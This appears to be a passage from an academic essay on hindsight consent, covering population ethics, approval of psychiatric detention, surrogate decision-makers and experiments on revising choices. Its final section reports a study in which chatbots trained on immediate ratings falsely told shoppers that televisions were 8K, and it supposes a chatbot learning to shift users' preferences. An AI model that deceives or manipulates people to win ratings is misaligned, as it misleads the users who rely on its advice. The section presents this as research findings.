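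Preferring an empty world to a utopia doesn't commit a defender of the theory to killing everyone when the future population would be small, since people who exist strongly want to go on living. But suppose killing all ten billion people alive would frustrate each of them by 1,000 units, for a total of 10 trillion. If the future would otherwise contain 100 trillion people with one unit of frustration each, their total frustration would be 100 trillion. By this theory, killing everyone now would be better, unless we added a rule against killing that didn't depend on the sum.

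Asking people whether they object to having been created can avoid this result. The person with the paper cut objects to the cut, but if her only alternative was never to have existed, she doesn't object to having been created. She judges her life as a whole, so its good parts can make up for the bad ones, whereas antifrustrationism counts only the bad parts. On this test, both the utopia and the empty world are acceptable.

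### What the endorsement test has to borrow

The test is fairly easy to apply to future people whose existence doesn't depend on the act. In an example from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, a couple will have one child, either a girl or a boy with equal probability, and a stranger can help them move to one of two places. In the first, the child will have a well-being of 60, girl or boy. In the second, a girl will have 40 and a boy 80. The expected total is 60 in both places, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey choose the first place, because helping someone who would otherwise be at 40 matters more than helping someone who would otherwise be at 60.

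The stranger can't ask the child, but he knows that a girl would object by 20 to the second place and a boy would object by 20 to the first. He can compare these objections and give extra weight to the girl's because she would be worse off. He doesn't have to decide whether existing is better than not existing, since his choice has no effect on who is born.

Nina can't avoid that question. One might try to give Clara a say by imagining all possible people choosing in advance, without knowing which of them will exist. Suppose there are a hundred possible people. One option would create ten of them with lives at 80, and the other would create ninety with lives at 10.

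| | Ten people at 80 | Ninety people at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating if not existing counts as 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Expected rating for someone certain to exist | 80 | 10 |

If the voters treat not existing as a rating of 0, they choose the larger population, because their expected rating is the total divided by a hundred. If each assumes that she will exist, they choose the smaller population, because they are comparing averages. So the result depends on how we count not existing, which the vote itself can't settle. According to *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma*, this is the main difficulty for L. W. Sumner's attempt to extend Rawls's social contract to possible people. His attempt requires that people benefit from coming into existence, and the paper denies that they do.

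The endorsement test counts against having the ill Clara because she would object, and Nina can know this without a theory of what makes lives good. The test permits Nina either to have the healthy Clara or not to. Many people would count this as an advantage over total utilitarianism, since they think that having children is up to her. But a defender of the test who wants to say that Clara's happiness gives Nina a reason to have her must borrow the idea that a happy life makes the world better, or is good for the person who lives it.

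Permission is harder to accept when a government is deciding whether to burn its coal. Its choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy. If the government burns the coal and those people have lives worth living, none of them can object, even if leaving it in the ground would have produced a different and far better-off population. To criticise the policy on behalf of future generations, a defender of the test has to compare the lives of two different populations, and asking the people in either one whether they are glad to exist won't show which policy is better.

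## How real hindsight and predictions of it compare

Several of the theories above depend on guesses about what people want or what they would think of an act. Researchers can ask psychiatric patients what they think of their detention and check how well relatives know each other's wishes, but nobody can ask a person who will never exist for her opinion.

### Patients detained for treatment

Stone called his account of civil commitment the Thank You Theory, and many detained patients do come to approve of their detention. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports on interviews with 1,353 involuntary patients in ten European countries three months after their admission, when 152 were still in hospital. In the interviews, 847 patients (62.6%) approved of their admission and 506 (37.4%) disapproved.

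*Manic episode, aggressive behavior and poor insight* gives the original sample as 2,030, and these patients made up only two-thirds of it. If all of the other 677 approved, the share would be 75%, and if none did, it would be 42%. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who are still angry about their detention may be the least willing to talk to researchers, so 62.6% could well be too high.

The share of patients lost to follow-up also differed between countries. *Suicidality and Hostility following Involuntary Hospital Treatment* gives figures for involuntary patients whose hostility researchers assessed at admission and again later. By three months the researchers had lost 20 of 309 patients in Bulgaria, 57 of 201 in the Czech Republic and 40 of 145 in Germany. If Czech patients seemed more grateful than Bulgarian ones, part of the reason might be that the researchers had lost a larger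 share of the ungrateful Czech patients.

The date of the interview may matter as well. Among the Bulgarian patients, 65% showed moderate or high hostility at admission, 25% after one month and 7% after three. A researcher who asks patients to judge their detention after one month will meet more hostile patients than one who asks after three, and may hear less favorable judgments for that reason. Hostility isn't the same as disapproval, though, since a patient can calmly think that her detention was wrong.

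Such studies leave out some patients. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, which covers eleven European countries, included only people who could give informed consent to taking part. That is a proper rule for research, but it excludes some of the patients least able to decide about treatment, the people for whom Stone and Dworkin thought interference was easiest to justify.

In the ten-country study, 57.7% of patients who had received medication by force approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They found no clear link between approval and seclusion or physical restraint. Forced medication may have made patients resent their admission, or staff may have used force mainly on patients who objected most strongly from the start and went on objecting. Because the study didn't assign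 treatments at random, it can't separate these explanations.

Women, and patients with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, were also more likely to disapprove. Some of the patients with psychotic disorders were probably still too ill to judge. But if we discount patients' disapproval because they are ill and accept their approval because they are better, hindsight will almost always favour the hospital.

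*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* comes close to this problem. It surveyed involuntary patients at two South African psychiatric hospitals and found that those with good "insight" were more likely to be relieved and pleased about their admission. But its measure of insight also covered whether patients recognised that they had needed hospital treatment, and people who think they needed it are unsurprisingly happier about having been admitted.

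In the same study, patients' answers depended heavily on the question. At discharge, two-thirds recognised the need for their stay, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about it. Many patients thus admitted that they had needed treatment without being glad of it, whereas in the examples of the scorpion and the missed plane, people were glad of the result without accepting the act. About half the patients said their opinions about the admission hadn't mattered.

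Experience of detention doesn't always make people think better of it. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, the 45 participants who had been in hospital under a prefectural governor's order had a lower opinion of this scheme than participants who hadn't experienced it. But participants gave their opinions only once, and about the scheme in general, so we don't know whether these 45 thought they themselves should have stayed free, or what they had thought beforehand.

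A doctor who detains patients because he expects their approval will therefore often be wrong. If later consent is what justifies detention, as Carter thought, the detention of the 506 who disapproved needs some other justification. We also can't tell from these studies whether the approval of the other 847 was manufactured. To find out, we would need to know what the same patients would have thought without treatment, and whether treatment restored their old concerns or replaced them with new ones.

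### Relatives as predictors

The unconscious patient can't give a verdict before the doctor has to act, so the doctor asks her family. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published a systematic review of studies testing how well this works. In these studies, researchers ask someone what treatment she would want in various imaginary situations, and separately ask a relative or other likely decision-maker to predict her answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

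According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of people, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the predictions were right 68% of the time overall (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%), 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health, and only 58% when it involved dementia. This fits Phillips and Wendler's point that relatives predict little better than chance after a large change in health, which is also when doctors are most likely to need them.

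The review found that a single informal conversation between family members didn't improve predictions. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 paper on older couples, reports similar research in which neither earlier discussions nor formal appointment as a healthcare proxy seems to make people much more accurate. Discussion mainly makes them less likely to say that they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people drew confidence from earlier talks with their partners. If the talks increase confidence without increasing accuracy, a doctor should be careful about preferring the relative who sounds most certain.

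Surrogates mispredict partly because they substitute their own wishes for the patient's. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which the judgements of 62.5% of surrogates reflected what they themselves wanted for the patient. In the interviews with older couples, partners believed they should follow the patient's wishes but couldn't put their own entirely aside, which suggests that selfishness is not the only reason. Some of their errors may have come from their own attitudes to risk.

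These percentages measure agreement with the answer a competent person gave about an imaginary illness. Researchers have no way to find out what treatment she wants once she is incapacitated. When a husband's prediction differs from his wife's answer, researchers count his prediction as wrong, though she may have misjudged how she would feel and he may have known her better than she knew herself. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, and relatives might do better or worse on smaller questions, such as how long to leave a drip in.

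### Statistics and the patient's own writings

Because of such results, the review recommends other ways of predicting what patients would choose. Under one proposal, researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want, and a statistical model would predict a patient's choice from the answers of people who resemble her in age, illness, religion and so on. A later proposal is to adapt a language model to the individual patient, using her emails, messages and earlier medical decisions.

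A statistical model could beat the relatives' 68% accuracy without knowing anything about the individual patient. Suppose 80 out of every 100 people would refuse a ventilator in a certain condition. A model that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about every patient who would have wanted the ventilator. If relatives are equally accurate about both kinds of patient, they are right about 68% of those who would have wanted it.

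| Errors per 100 patients | Model that always predicts refusal | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator withheld from someone who wanted it | 20 | about 6 |
| Ventilator given to someone who didn't want it | 0 | about 26 |
| Total | 20 | 32 |

The model makes fewer mistakes than the relatives, but the relatives do less harm if withholding a wanted ventilator is at least twice as bad as giving an unwanted one. A yes-or-no prediction leaves out how strongly each patient would mind each mistake. The same problem arose with the informed patients, most of whom would have refused the drip.

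A model trained on a patient's own words might do more for people with unusual preferences, because it could pick up how they differ from others. But a patient who complained about hospitals in a message to her sister may have been tired that day, and may never have pictured herself dying without a ventilator. Researchers would also need something to test the model's predictions against, and the easiest thing to use is again the patient's answer to an imaginary case.

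Even a perfect predictor wouldn't settle whether the doctor should act on its predictions. It would correctly predict that Harsanyi's Ron will ask for drug B, and a doctor who acted on that prediction would give him the worse drug. We could instead train the predictor to predict what Ron would choose if he knew more. But a high score would show only that it can predict the results of one procedure for informing him, not that the procedure is good.

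Knowing what someone would choose is also different from having her permission. A friend who could always predict your vote would still have no right to cast it for you. While the patient is unconscious, a good prediction may be the best evidence the doctor can get, and he should use it. Once she wakes up, he has to ask her, even if he is sure of the answer.

### Choices that break an accepted principle

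Some experiments give people better information about their own choices between gambles for money and observe what they do with it. These choices seem remote from the ward, but the experiments test whether people will correct their mistakes once they see them, as many models of the informed person assume.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first presented six principles of rational choice. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each principle, participants could have a choice made for them according to the principle or choose for themselves. About 85% opted for the principle. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as preferring C to A. Only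 about 10% accepted these.

Participants then chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt them into breaking the principles. Accepting a principle didn't seem to help people follow it. They broke principles they had accepted in 30% of cases and principles they hadn't accepted in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every case in which she had accepted a principle and then broken it. She could change her choice of gambles, drop the principle, do both, or change nothing. Real money depended on these decisions. The results for 468 violations, with four of the six principles shown separately, were as follows. In the remaining few percent of cases, participants changed their choices in other ways.

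| | Left both as they were | Dropped the principle | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| The opposite rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |

The principle about irrelevant alternatives requires that if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A from A and B. Independence requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble not reverse your preference between them. Dominance requires, roughly, that you take the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given prize.

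Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves regarded as mistakes. They are more cautious about the 37% who left a contradiction in place. Some of these people may not have understood the explanation, and others may have been tired. Participants left 31% of violations alone at their first opportunity to revise their choices under a principle and 40% at their last, though this difference too could be due to chance.

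A shorter online experiment with 500 people tested only independence and its opposite. When people had accepted independence but broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time and dropped it 24% of the time. But when they had accepted and broken the opposite rule, they also changed their choices 31% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. If so, some people will change their choices to fit almost any rule they are shown, and we can't assume that a revised choice is wiser.

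The online participants also took a puzzle test that measures whether people stop to reflect. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% versus 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the view that clearer thinkers are more attached to the principle.

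In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball cite Railton and hope that people's reconsidered choices come closer to what they would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement, presenting the same choice in several ways. When a student's answers conflicted, they showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to see how often students would change an answer merely because they were asked about it.

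The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs to make them agree, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. By the end of that session, their inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and their circular preferences had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3% of possible cases.

People can become more consistent without getting closer to what they really want, for example by always picking the first option. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared the final choices from the two sessions. If students were converging on real preferences, their final choices should agree across sessions more than their first choices did. The final choices did agree more, but only slightly, at 72.2% compared with 68.1%. Some inconsistencies also came back between sessions. The typical student went from six inconsistencies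 to two during the first session, had more than two when she returned, and finished the second session with one.

In 45.7% of revisions, students said they had made a mistake at first. In another 38.4%, they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as accepting the principle, since deliberation may have helped students understand their preferences. But the students' answers don't show whether the second group of revisions came from better understanding or from new preferences that the experiment gave them. If the preferences were new, the students' approval of the revised choice would be a mild case of manufactured approval.

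Students broke one principle about as often at the end (14.2% of possible cases) as at first (13.9%). Under this principle, a later choice between two investments shouldn't depend on whether you earlier turned down a safe one. Perhaps some students thought the way they had reached a choice was a good reason to decide it differently, much as Ruth thought her uncle's promise mattered apart from the holiday. Benjamin and colleagues tested one explanation, that the safe option changes what counts as a gain or a loss, and found that it didn't fit the data.

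A problem with both experiments is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to see. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to reduce this problem. They left out the absurd opposite rules, whose presence may have made the real ones look more attractive. They called each principle a "choice assistant" rather than a rule, and let participants review together all the choices it applied to, including those that had followed it. They also used gambles that give people a reason to break the principles. In one example, a random number determines the state, and each gamble pays as follows.

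| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore the better choice by dominance. In state 4, however, someone who took the first gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. If she hates that kind of regret, she may prefer the second gamble even when fully informed.

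In Herweg and colleagues' study of 237 participants in Bonn, acceptance of four principles averaged 61%, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for a relative of independence. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the participant finally accepted the principle and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the participant finally rejected the principle and kept violating it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. Nearly 80% of the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study were mistakes, if we count them in roughly the same way and leave out the unclear cases. The comparison isn't exact, because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had initially accepted the principle.

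So the effect of informing people about their choices depends heavily on how it is done, as we would expect from Velleman's objection to Brandt. It isn't clear which change made the difference. Herweg and colleagues showed some participants the gambles in a table that made regret obvious and gave others the same information in words, but the format had no systematic effect.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyses Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and reports a new experiment with 451 people that focused on irrelevant alternatives. It confirms that people want to follow the principles, but finds evidence that they regard violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. It suggests that the other principles may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when somebody points it out.

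This matters for Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone's preferences obey both transitivity and independence. The evidence that people want to correct their violations is fairly good for transitivity and poor for independence. A utilitarian can reply that independence is a principle about how people ought to choose, regardless of what students do in an hour-long laboratory experiment. That may be true, but they then have to defend the principle by argument, and can't say that people would accept its consequences if they noticed them.

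### Chatbots trained on hindsight

In the experiments on gambles, nobody lived with the results of a choice before revising it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what difference the results make when people's ratings train a machine. Companies commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, before they know whether the advice was any good, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too hopeful.

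Liang and colleagues proposed simulating what happens after a conversation before collecting the rating. In their main example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models whose features only the chatbot can see. After she decides, a second AI model works out the result, for example that the television she bought isn't 8K, and then she rates the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what she buys, but it gains nothing by making her expect too much from her purchase.

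The "shoppers" in training were also AI models. Liang and colleagues used one large language model both to simulate the consequences and to stand in for the human raters, and trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each task. They scored the outcome by what they call true utility, which is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If she buys a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid. Someone who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 therefore scores 0.8.

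When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed two televisions were 8K when neither was. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both measures rose, and the chatbot truthfully said none of the televisions was 8K.

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped with one of the two chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5, once right after deciding and again after the buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

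| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two chatbots about equally. After they learned the results, their rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a full point, while their rating of the one trained on hindsight feedback hardly changed. First impressions therefore predicted hindsight well when the chatbot had told the truth, but poorly when training had rewarded it for pleasing people. Liang and colleagues also found that people's immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but found no significant correlation for the other.

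This study is the clearest evidence here that judging after the results can be better than judging before them, because it had a comparison group and a measure of success that didn't depend on anyone's approval. Hindsight helped because shoppers had been missing one fact that bore directly on what they wanted, and they later learned it. They were like Ahmed, who had the wrong journey time, and very different from Ruth, whose tastes the bank would change.

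The experiment couldn't have detected a change like Ruth's. Liang and colleagues told each participant what to look for, so nobody could decide halfway through that 8K didn't matter. They also treat the user's preferences as fixed in their theory. A real shopper might change her mind, especially if the chatbot was persuasive. She would then keep the television and give the chatbot five out of five in hindsight, and a chatbot trained on her ratings would learn to change other customers' preferences too.
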